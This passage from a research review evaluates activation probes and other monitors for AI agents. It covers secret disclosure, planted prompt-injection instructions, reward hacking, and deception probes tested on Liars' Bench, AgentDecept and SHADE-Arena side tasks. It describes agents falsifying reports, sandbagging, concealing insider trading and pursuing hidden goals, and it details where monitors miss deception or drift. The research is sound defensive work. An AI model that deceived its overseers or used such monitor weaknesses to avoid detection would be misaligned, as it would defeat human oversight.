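These results don't establish whether the probe had learned to detect the decision to break a rule or just that the secret was about to appear in the output. Raghav tested this by running new Qwen3-32B episodes in which the operator's rule allowed the target to share the value. In some episodes the peer asked for the value at once, and in others it was instructed to wait until its fifth message. The table gives the share of disclosing turns with probe scores above the original threshold.

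| Disclosure | Directly after reading the secret | Not directly after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 45 of 46 (98%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permitted, peer asks at once | 35 of 36 (97%) | 24 of 73 (33%) |
| Permitted, peer asks later | 91 of 91 (100%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

Nearly every disclosure made directly after the file read exceeded the threshold, whether or not it was permitted. When the disclosure did not directly follow a file read and the peer asked right away, forbidden disclosures exceeded the threshold about twice as often as permitted ones, a difference of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 49).

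Even this difference may arise because the probe is responding to pressure rather than to the rule. Of the 77 forbidden disclosures, 51 followed a refusal or a hedge, while no target with permission ever resisted. Consistent with this, the median score did not change when Raghav reran the leaking turns with a rule that allowed sharing but kept the earlier refusals in the transcript.

When disclosures are not split by whether they followed a file read, more than half of the probe's apparent sensitivity to the rule comes from the position of a tool result. Across all disclosures, 83% of the forbidden ones and 54% of the permitted ones (with the peer asking at once) exceeded the threshold, a gap of 29 points. But 60% of forbidden disclosures followed a read, compared with 33% of permitted ones. If permitted disclosures had followed a read equally often, about 71% of them would have exceeded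 the threshold, and the gap would have been 12 points.

The probe detects more than whether the model has just read the protected file. A flag for that read had an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen3-32B development episodes, compared with 0.96 for the probe. Among turns directly after a read, the probe still separated leaking from non-leaking turns with an AUROC of 0.85.

Much of the probe's information arrives with the latest input. On gpt-oss-20b, a probe restricted to the tokens added since the previous turn (the peer's message and any tool results) reached 0.93 on development episodes, though it raised many more false alarms than the main probe at the same nominal threshold. The activations at those tokens still reflect earlier context through attention, but a text classifier that counted words and word pairs in the latest message alone, with the secret masked, also reached 0.93 on Qwen3-32B, only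 slightly below the probe.

The target never disclosed the secret in any control episode, so the 5% false positive rate doesn't cover turns in which an agent reads a value and legitimately passes it on. On those turns, the false positive rate per turn was 97% to 100%. An agent whose job is to look things up and report them would take such turns routinely.

The findings come from one task template and two models, with random strings as secrets that an ordinary text filter could have caught.

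### Exposure to an attack is not the same as falling for it

A tool result can also contain an attack, and a probe may then detect the attack whether or not the agent obeys it. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, separated receiving an attack from obeying it in 280 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. Forty cases contained no attack. In 99, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, received the planted instructions but did not follow them, and in 141 its next tool call was unsafe.

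Sinha first trained a probe with unsafe cases as positives and all others as negatives. Before the tool call, it flagged all 141 unsafe cases, but also all 99 cases in which the model ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 clean cases. It separated ignored attacks from clean cases with an AUROC of 1.000, although both were negatives in training. The probe was meant to separate obeyed attacks from ignored ones before the call, and its AUROC for that was 0.672.

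A logistic probe trained only on attacked cases did better, reaching 0.853 at predicting the unsafe call and 0.795 when no user task appeared in both the training and test data. The activations therefore contained information about the coming action, which the first probe had mostly not captured because exposure was easier to learn. The text also contained this information, since a word-based classifier reached 0.855 and 0.780 in the same two tests.

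It is hard to predict what a probe will learn from such a mixture. With the same labelling, a probe on OLMo-2-7B detected both exposure and the coming action. A probe on Mistral-7B predicted the action fairly well, at 0.835, but ranked exposure backwards: it tended to score clean cases above ignored attacks. Nearly 90% of the negatives in the Mistral data were ignored attacks, so the presence of an attack was only weak evidence for the "unsafe" label. An operator cannot tell from that label whether a probe detects both exposure and the coming action or only the action.

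This matters for thresholds because the frequency of attacks varies between environments. A probe that responds to exposure to hostile or odd text will raise more alarms where such text is common, even if the agent always handles it correctly. This sensitivity may help explain why the false alarm rates Gao measured exceeded their target, since that probe took its reading at the first model call after a planted tool result. However, the experiment does not isolate the cause.

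### The same score in a new environment

Changing the environment can alter the false positive rate even when the task hardly changes. The Qwen3-32B test episodes include five of Raghav's scenarios, which differ mainly in the kind of secret. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 in each. In episodes without a leak, the same threshold flagged from 1.9% of turns when the secret was a procurement price to 14.3% when it was an integration code. Each figure comes from few episodes, only about ten for the integration code, so part of the spread is probably chance.

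Sinha also moved probes between environments. The logistic probe that reached 0.853 on office tasks fell to 0.684 on travel tasks and to 0.572 on the original tasks with reworded attacks. A simpler probe, which compares an activation with the average of each class, scored lower than the logistic probe on the original data, at 0.763, but higher on the travel tasks, at 0.837, and on the reworded attacks, at 0.756. The travel tasks contained only 15 unsafe calls and the reworded attacks 33, too few to rank the two probes with confidence.

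A score can also stay associated with a type of model even when it no longer tracks what the model does. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned models on harmless data, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. They then trained a classifier on the activations to distinguish the model fine-tuned only on harmless data from the one fine-tuned only on reward hacking, giving a score between 0 and 1.

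They ran these models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, to which they had added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. The table shows the results for Qwen.

| Fine-tuning data | Mean activation score | Steps with an exploit, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mixture "Mix05" | 0.816 | 0.7% |
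| Mixture "Mix10" | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mixture "Mix50" | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The model with the lowest mean score cheated more often than the model with the highest, which rarely cheated. After training on reward hacking alone, models from two other families, Llama and Falcon, had mean scores of 0.751 and 0.999 but never used an exploit.

The published exploit rates are probably twice the true ones. Each is the sum of the rates for two categories, and those two rates are identical. The paper's prediction data also contain only 184 exploit steps, but the published rates imply about 367. Halving the rates does not change the order of the models.

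Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score reflects a general tendency, which leads to a risky action only when the situation offers an opportunity. That is plausible, but the comparison varies the fine-tuning and not the available exploits, so it does not directly test the role of opportunity. The classifier also learned to recognise a kind of training, so it is unsurprising that it does this better than it predicts single actions. Within the pooled Qwen data, the score was of some use in predicting the next step, with an AUROC of 0.769 for exploits but only 0.565 for a broader category of bad actions. Adding the model's uncertainty and features of the situation improved the prediction of bad actions.

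The study's second environment, the simulated shop WebShop, adds little evidence on this question. A predictor that combined activation scores with uncertainty predicted Qwen's bad purchases with an AUROC of 0.596, based on 30 such purchases. The study did not compare it with predictors that used other information in WebShop, so the evidence that context matters comes from ALFWorld.

### When the topic is the same and the action differs

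*The Entanglement Wall* offers a more controlled test of whether a probe separates a risky subject from a wrong action. Dominik Schwarz, its author, trained probes on five models to distinguish openly harmful requests from everyday harmless ones. Schwarz set each probe's threshold so that 95% of a separate set of harmful requests scored above it, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have similar wording, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack.

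The probes detected 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds had flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts meant to be hard for safety filters, so an operator relying on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms.

The probes still carried some information about the action, since the harmful request in a pair scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But scores varied more between topics than within pairs, so no single threshold could separate the classes well. Even with thresholds refitted on labelled pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%.

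Other classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite error, flagging at most 21% of the harmless requests but detecting only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Two more complex probes, fitted on a more varied reference collection, did better on these pairs. They detected 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and falsely flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, their detection rates ranged from 56% to 91%, so their thresholds did not transfer reliably either.

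Classifiers trained on the matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, which shows that the activations contain the distinction. The problem was the broad training data, in which dangerous topics and harmful requests nearly always occur together. Using words instead of activations would not have solved it, since word-based classifiers trained on the same broad data did even worse, with AUROCs falling from about 0.98 to between 0.54 and 0.57.

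The pairs are synthetic, single-turn requests in English, and Schwarz alone labelled them. The study used no agents or tool calls, so it isolates the effect of topic but cannot show how large that effect would be in an agent episode.

### The step to deception probes

None of these experiments tested a probe for deception in an agent's reports. Context will probably change the scores of deception probes too, since they use the same kind of classifier on the same kind of activations. The direction and size of the change would have to be measured.

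More specifically, a deception probe may respond to situations in which models tend to deceive. In the AgentDecept task with the unreadable return label, the honest and deceptive agents received the same bad tool result. If deception in the training data mostly follows problems like this, an honest admission of failure could also score high. A useful test would compare honest and deceptive reports that follow the same tool result, much as Sinha compared obeyed and ignored attacks. Successful, uneventful episodes would make poor negatives for this test.

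Missed deception is more worrying but also more speculative. Suppose an agent has falsely claimed for thirty turns that its tests pass. If its activations adapt to that role as Gemma's did in the chakra conversation, a probe that relies on a representation of falsehood could score the final false report as true. The Gemma experiments make this conceivable, but they included no tool calls and no agent with a task to finish.

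## How deception probes perform outside their training data

Apollo Research reported in 2025 that linear probes could detect deception almost perfectly in scenarios the probes had not been trained on. Results from later tests on other data range from near-perfect ranking to worse than chance, sometimes for the same probe on the same model.

### Apollo's probes on Llama-3.3-70B

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on two simple datasets. The first contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt this kind of probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and describe how it works. They write the same factual statement, for example about the blue whale, into the model's reply under both instructions, but leave out the last five tokens, which determine whether the statement is true or false. The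 scored text is identical under both instructions, so the probe can only learn the effect of the instruction. Apollo's second dataset consists of role-playing scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie.

The test scenarios were more realistic. In some, Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probe separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of responses in unrelated chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

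These two results use different negatives. The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones, while the 1% false positive rate is measured only on chats unrelated to deception. Honest responses in a scenario about fraud could exceed the threshold far more often. Apollo Research acknowledges in its summary that the probe scores unrelated chats much lower, so it may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself. An agent that audits expense claims would produce a lot of such text.

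The role-play probe had the opposite weakness. It separated honest from deceptive responses well but did not separate deceptive responses from unrelated chat. With such a probe, a threshold set on ordinary chat would miss most deception despite the high AUROC within the scenarios. Another probe read the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. It separated deceptive responses from unrelated chat almost perfectly.

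Apollo also published individual failures. The probe fired on one honest response for no apparent reason, and on honest confessions of earlier deception. The confessions are a problem for monitoring agents, because operators want an agent to correct its false claims. GPT-4o, given only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes, although the team had spent more effort on the probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that performance was not yet good enough for a robust defence.

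### The same data on smaller models

In 2026 an independent researcher reproduced Apollo's nine published AUROCs from its released scores, then ran the same response texts through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained each probe on one of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. The models' mean AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but the mean over the 30 cross-dataset tests was 0.468, slightly worse than chance.

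Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. These five worse-than-chance results lower the mean, but the other 25 tests still average only 0.52.

The comparison with Apollo is limited for several reasons:

- The small models did not write the responses. They processed text from Llama-3.3-70B, and the labels describe that model's deception.
- Small models may represent deception less clearly. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes for false statements on nine models, and every design did far worse on the smallest model of each family.
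- Three datasets allow only six transfers per model, and two of the datasets differ greatly in format. The role-playing responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers. Even the 1-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples, which suggests that the probe could use a shortcut.
- The test did not include the contrasting instructions on which Apollo trained its main probe.

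The choice of layer may matter too. The researcher read activations at 27.5% of each model's depth, to match Apollo. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used the same datasets and one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, but read layer 15, about halfway through, because another study had found the best transfer there. Their role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the earlier test. On two versions of the insider-trading scenario, it reached 0.706 and 0.874. The reversal is therefore not a fixed property of the model or the data, though the layer may not explain the whole difference, because Yoo and Skapars also processed the activations differently.

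In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, probes trained on contrasting instructions reached up to 0.992 on one new dataset, AI Liar, but at most 0.706 on role-playing, where Apollo's probe reached 0.964. The paper suggests two possible reasons for this uneven transfer, that Apollo's model was larger and that AI Liar resembles the training data. The resemblance is that AI Liar's honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs, while in the role-playing data the deception is in the answer itself.

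Deception probes do not always transfer better between datasets in larger models. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. One dataset contained contrasting instructions, another contained role-play, and the third, from the MASK benchmark, contained answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the dataset it was trained on. The six transfers between datasets averaged 0.53 for the smallest model and 0.42 for the largest. With the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on contrasting instructions scored 0.147 on MASK, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

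Kumar's figures are not fully consistent. A separate analysis of layers gives a mean of 0.602 for what should be the same six transfers on the largest model, though this is still far below the results within a dataset. Kumar also scored only the last token. In *Probing and Steering*, that method did worst on new data, at 0.571 compared with 0.722 for the mean over tokens.

### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a broader test that includes the model Apollo used. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. A response counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false. The benchmark defines a model's belief as what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

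The benchmark's main probe is trained on contrasting instructions and aggregates its scores by taking their mean. Its threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers left unflagged is near chance on most of the datasets. The probe's mean AUROC over five datasets is 0.682 for Llama-3.3-70B and between 0.527 and 0.570 for the other three models.

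In the hardest dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and it lies if it denies knowing an answer it has shown it knows. On Llama, the benchmark's probe, which reads layer 20, has an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model, and its AUROC was 0.936. However, at the Alpaca threshold, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies.

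The lies mostly scored above the honest answers, but all of the lies scored below the top 1% of ordinary chat responses, so a threshold set to flag that 1% would miss every lie.

Even the AUROC is weaker evidence of lie detection than it looks, because 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies with the exact words "I do not know the answer", the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. The remaining signal may reflect what the model knows, or differences between the questions. The wording could also explain the reversal at layer 20, because a probe that gives denials low scores will rank most of the lies below most of the honest answers, whatever else it detects.

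Setting new thresholds did not solve the problem across the benchmark. When Al Zami and colleagues set each threshold on Llama so that 1% of a dataset's own honest answers exceeded it, the layer-40 probe caught 32% of the lies. Setting thresholds with the datasets' own honest answers instead of Alpaca changed the average of the accuracy rates for lies and honest answers by a few hundredths at most. Most of the loss therefore comes from overlap between the probe's scores for lies and honest answers, which no threshold can remove.

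Al Zami and colleagues also trained probes on single datasets and tested them on the others, much like the test on small models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the mean AUROC was 0.983 within a dataset and 0.732 across datasets, with 6 of 30 transfers below chance. On Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large, the mean across datasets was only 0.559, so model size alone does not determine how well a probe transfers.

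The same probe can perform very differently on different datasets, so a good result on one new dataset is weak evidence that it will do well on another. On the insider-trading data in Liars' Bench, the layer-40 probe trained on contrasting instructions tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The same probe reached an AUROC of 0.971 on a separate collection from the UK AI Security Institute, which contained 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers by Llama.

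In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether a different layer, a more complex probe or other types of lies in the training data would help. They trained probes on the benchmark's examples plus 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and evaluated them on four Liars' Bench datasets with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows the AUROC of their logistic probe at two depths. For comparison, the last column gives results for probes trained on half of each test dataset, with the follow-up question added.

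| Test dataset | 20% of depth | 66% of depth | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about being human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers in harmful contexts | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The deeper layer helped on the first two datasets and hurt on the third. More complex probes did not consistently perform better. Training on all three types of lie together was never the best choice, and the best single type depended on the dataset and the layer. Moustafa and colleagues counted detections at a default probability of 0.5 and did not test thresholds with a fixed false positive rate. Their results therefore show lost separation and reversal but give little evidence of how an alarm would behave.

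### Probes trained and tested on agents

AgentDecept tests deception probes on agents, but the probes were also trained on agent data. Zhang and colleagues built its 477 task variants from 257 everyday tasks. Each variant adds one of six kinds of pressure, such as a notice that threatens the agent's future eligibility, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. Each variant also has a counterpart without the pressure. The agents had up to 60 turns.

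A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each episode three times against the record of what the agent had seen and done. Honestly reported failures do not count as deception. The judge distinguishes three kinds of misleading report:

- **Falsification** is an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
- **Concealment** leaves out an important fact that the agent knew.
- **Equivocation** uses evasive wording about a problem that the agent had seen.

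Deception rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% of judged episodes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most cases were falsification.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained a logistic probe on layer 27 for each kind of deception. They trained on real episodes and added synthetic dialogues because concealment and equivocation were rare. They then tested the probes on episodes from Gemini agents, using the highest token score in each episode as its score. They set each threshold by the share of neutral turns that scored above it, but counted detections per episode.

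| Probe | AUROC | Detected at 1% of neutral turns | Detected at 2% | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Any of the three | 0.943 | 17.9% (7 of 39) | 35.9% (14 of 39) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

These results show how sensitive an alarm can be to its threshold, but not how a probe trained on chat would transfer to agents. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 7 of 37 is wide, at about 9% to 34%.

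Many of the deceptive episodes have scores within a narrow range. The falsification probe catches 14 fewer of the 37 at the 1% threshold than at the 2% threshold. If an operator chose the 2% threshold and all scores later fell by the small gap between the two thresholds, detection would drop from 57% to 19% while the AUROC stayed at 0.979.

The AUROC of 0.979 also limits how many negative episodes can have exceeded the 1% threshold, if it compares whole episodes as the published counts suggest. Because 30 of the 37 positive episodes scored below the threshold, at most 7 of the 295 negative episodes can have exceeded it without lowering the AUROC further. At 16 turns per episode, flagging 1% of the turns in the negative episodes would mean about 47 flagged turns. Either these turns cluster in very few episodes, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold score higher than the turns in the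 negative test episodes. In the second case, the threshold was stricter than it needed to be.

### Transfer to agents from a broad dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues directly tested whether probes transfer to agents, and their results are the strongest evidence that they can. Their training dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false. Most are simple conversations, many of which include a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?"

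The tests used agents in two simulated work environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had a normal task, and in some episodes a system prompt also told it to carry out a hidden side task. After every step (a tool call and its result), a question about unauthorised actions was added, and the probe scored the activations twice, once with "No" filled in as the answer and once with "Yes". The step's score was the difference between the two. The best probe AUROCs were 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, slightly higher than those of the strongest language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions.

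Detection was much lower at a strict threshold, one that 1% of benign steps exceed. The table gives the SHADE-Arena results at this threshold for the three largest agent models.

| Agent's model | Best probe at this threshold | Steps detected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Covariance probe | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Covariance probe | 64.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Set of linear probes | 45.6% |

The covariance probe uses how activations vary together across tokens, as well as their mean. On Kimi K3, its AUROC was 0.98. A set of linear probes, one per layer, had an AUROC of 0.89 on the same model but detected only 16.4% of steps, about a quarter as many as the covariance probe. A moderate difference in AUROC can therefore accompany a large difference in detection.

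The labeling lowers these rates because every step after the start of the side task counts as a positive, even if the step itself is harmless, so perfect detection is not a realistic target. The choice of threshold raises them because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the benign steps of the same test data. The rates therefore show what the probes could achieve with a correct threshold, but they don't show whether a threshold from other data would work. The team also warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

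### Three explanations for the gap

Narrow training data is the explanation with the most direct support. Kumar asked Gemma 3 to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm. For the largest model, the mean AUROC of a probe trained on plain text fell to 0.485. When the training data included some of the styles, probes also did well on styles left out of training. But part of this recovery came from switching layers, since a probe trained only on plain text averaged 0.92 at the new layer.

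Combining different datasets also helps. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues raised the mean AUROC on an unseen dataset from 0.732 to 0.850 by training on all the other datasets together. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results on agents kept improving as they increased the training set from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Moustafa and colleagues did not benefit from mixing types of lie, but their mixture was much smaller and came from a single source. Variety in the setting may matter more than variety in the type of lie.

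Probes may also fail outside their training data because deception takes several forms that share no single direction in the model's activations. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. The comparison is tilted towards the instructions, because the team tried only three layers and all the facts were short statements.

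They then tested probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment and bluffing, on ten datasets. With the original instructions, the mean AUROC was 0.689, and results ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. An operator could not count on reaching 0.797, because choosing the best probe for each dataset requires labels from the test data. Probes trained on the test datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so choosing the right kind of deception closes only about a third of the gap between the original instructions and training on the test data.

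The other evidence for separate forms is mixed. Kumar rejects a single direction partly because the main axis of variation in the activations separated the classes poorly, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80. This argument is weak, since every linear probe uses a single direction and Kumar's own probes reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The failed transfers are better evidence, but a probe that had learned dataset-specific cues would also fail to transfer.

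Some directions also transfer fairly well. Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the average activation of honest role-play characters from that of deceptive ones. This direction, which required no labelled lies, had a mean AUROC of 0.899 on the five Llama datasets. On Qwen2.5-72B the mean was 0.441, so the method is not reliable either. Yoo and Skapars found that a few components of the activations account for most of the transfer between their datasets, but they needed labels from the new data to find the best ones.

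The third explanation is that the labels often do not capture whether the model intends to deceive. In Kumar's contrasting-instructions data, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive contained a correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes ranked these examples as highly as the successful lies. They seem to detect the instruction to deceive, which is absent when an agent deceives without being told to.

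Natarajan and colleagues give an example of a deception probe raising a false alarm. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or play down facts, and an executive asks whether the company knew about the software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answers truthfully, but the probe trained on the original instructions still flags the answer. An agent that reports honestly under pressure could trigger the same error.

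AgentDecept deliberately excludes intent from its labels, so a report counts as falsification if the record contradicts it, whether or not the agent knew it was false. The probe also has no access to the agent's intentions, because the activations come from GLM-4.7-Flash, which did not write the reports. The AUROC of 0.979 shows that the probe can recognise reports the judge would call false, which is useful to an operator, but it does not show that the probe can detect lies.

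Probes can sometimes detect deception that isn't evident from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A probe separated denials by a model that had the goal from structurally identical denials by one that did not, with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight such models, however, the median AUROC was 0.908, and classifying by the model's own preference between admitting and denying the falsehood did about as well, at 0.913.

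These explanations overlap, because when a probe is trained on one kind of instruction, its training data is narrow, covers one form of deception and is labeled according to the instruction. Broadening the data is the most promising change, since it improved transfer in several experiments, but better transfer would not by itself show that the probe detects intent.

### Ranking, thresholds and depth

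Most of this evidence shows only how well probes rank examples. The tests on smaller models, the transfer tests by Kumar and by Yoo and Skapars, and the comparison of instructions by Natarajan and colleagues report AUROC without a threshold. The table lists the results reported at a 1% false positive rate and the data used to set each threshold.

| Test | Data used to set the threshold | Unit of the false positive rate | Detection |
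|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, deception scenarios | Unrelated chat | Responses | 95% to 99% of responses |
| Al Zami and colleagues, denied hazardous knowledge | Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | Responses | None of 139 lies |
| Al Zami and colleagues, five datasets on Llama | Honest answers in each test dataset | Responses | 32% of lies |
| Zhang and colleagues, falsification | Neutral agent turns | Turns | 18.9% of episodes |
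| Hollinsworth and colleagues, SHADE-Arena, best probe for each large model | Benign steps in the test data | Steps | 45.6% to 73.0% of steps |

Only the first two rows test whether a threshold from ordinary chat works elsewhere, and their results are opposite for the same model. The first row includes some agent data from the insider-trading scenario, in which the model plays a stock trader that acts through simulated tools and then reports to its manager. The thresholds in the last two rows come from agent data, so none of these results show how a threshold from chat performs over a long agent episode with many tool calls.

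There is even less evidence on episode depth. Zhang and colleagues reduce each episode to its highest token score, and Hollinsworth and colleagues pool the steps of all episodes, so neither set of results shows whether benign scores rise or fall between turn 2 and turn 40. The closest evidence comes from BashArena, where a general question about unrequested actions produced false positives on the long episodes, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked specifically about a hidden side task. This suggests that long episodes are harder, but BashArena's tasks also differ from SHADE-Arena's.

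They also changed the context around the same agent steps by keeping or removing the model's earlier reasoning. On the smallest Nemotron-3 model, keeping the reasoning lowered AUROCs by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. On the largest, AUROCs changed by less than 0.02. The way a system stores an agent's history can therefore reduce a probe's ranking to near chance, at least on a small model. This experiment also measured only ranking, so it would not have detected a shift of all scores together.

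## Measuring drift on agent traffic

An operator can look for drift by keeping the alarm fixed, grouping benign agent turns, and comparing each group's scores with those from the traffic used to set the threshold. This shows which groups score differently, but finding out why requires a controlled test. Distinguishing an offset from lost separation or reversal usually requires labelled examples of deception.

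### Freeze the alarm

The first step is to freeze the probe's weights, its layer, the aggregation rule and the threshold. Raghav committed all four to a code repository before collecting the gpt-oss-20b test episodes, so none of them could be fitted to those episodes.

An operator also has to convert transcripts into tokens the same way each time. By default, the chat templates of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 drop the model's earlier reasoning, while Kimi K3's keeps it, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this choice alone can change a small model's AUROC on the same steps. Replay can introduce similar differences. In Raghav's replays, 6,598 of 6,672 prompts for one provider came within one token of the length originally served, but only 18 of 313 did for a second provider. An operator who compared scores across the two providers could mistake a formatting difference for drift.

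The reference group should be the calibration set. Probes fit their training data better than new data, so a reference taken from the training set could make any new traffic look as if it had drifted.

### Group benign turns by depth, event and environment

For each turn, the operator records the number of tokens before it, the turn number, the event just before it (a user message, a tool result or an error) and the environment. The operator records the token count separately from the turn number because a single tool result can add 20,000 tokens.

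A detector's false positive rate can be much higher on tool results than on ordinary text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested text classifiers that detect planted instructions. One classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% and 66.9% of benign tool outputs in the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench, respectively. Another, Wolf Defender, flagged less than 1% in both benchmarks, so the problem depends on the detector.

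A harmless sequence of events can also trigger an alarm. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examined a detector whose false positive rate had been measured on sessions that contained an attack. In ordinary sessions, the detector flagged every agent that recalled something from memory, such as a team deadline, before sending an email. Its false positive rate therefore depended on how often each model used its memory before sending an email.

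An event's effect on probe scores can be brief. In Raghav's episodes where the agent had permission to share the secret and the peer asked at once, nearly every disclosure directly after the file read exceeded the threshold, but none of the 15 disclosures one turn later did. Of the 58 disclosures after that, 24 exceeded it, so the effect does not simply fade with time. Grouping disclosures by the immediately preceding event would show the initial drop, which a label for "a tool result occurred earlier" would hide.

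Some patterns appear only when the operator analyzes two variables together. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of frustration detection in clinical phone calls, found no overall effect of context depth because opposite effects in short and long utterances cancelled out. Overall rates can also hide differences between environments. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a comparison monitor that used no activations raised false alarms on 2.7% of cases overall but 14.3% in the Slack environment.

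Examining each variable separately, and then depth within each event type, is more practical than splitting traffic by all the variables at once. Five depth bands, three event types and four environments would produce 60 groups, many too small to use.

### Plot the median and upper quantiles

For each group, the operator plots the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores next to the threshold. An offset moves all three by about the same amount. If the scores become more spread out, the upper percentiles rise more than the median. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and 1% exceed the threshold. If their standard deviation grows by 30% and the median stays the same, the false positive rate rises to 3.7%, but a plot of medians alone would not show the change.

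The median score is a more reliable measure of a downward shift than the number of threshold crossings. If the threshold has a 1% false positive rate, 200 independent benign turns produce no crossings 13% of the time without any drift, so a count of zero is weak evidence of a shift. The median of 200 normally distributed scores has a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so a fall of one standard deviation would be obvious. The 99th percentile is much less certain because it depends on the two or three highest scores.

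### Count threshold crossings

In an invented example, an operator takes one late turn from each of 200 unrelated benign episodes. The threshold should flag 1% of them, or two turns, but nine exceed it. If the true rate were still 1%, the chance of nine or more crossings would be

P(X ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ_(k=0)^8 C(200, k) · 0.01^k · 0.99^(200−k) ≈ 0.0002

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k turns out of 200. The observed rate is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 8.3%, so the false positive rate on late turns has almost certainly risen.

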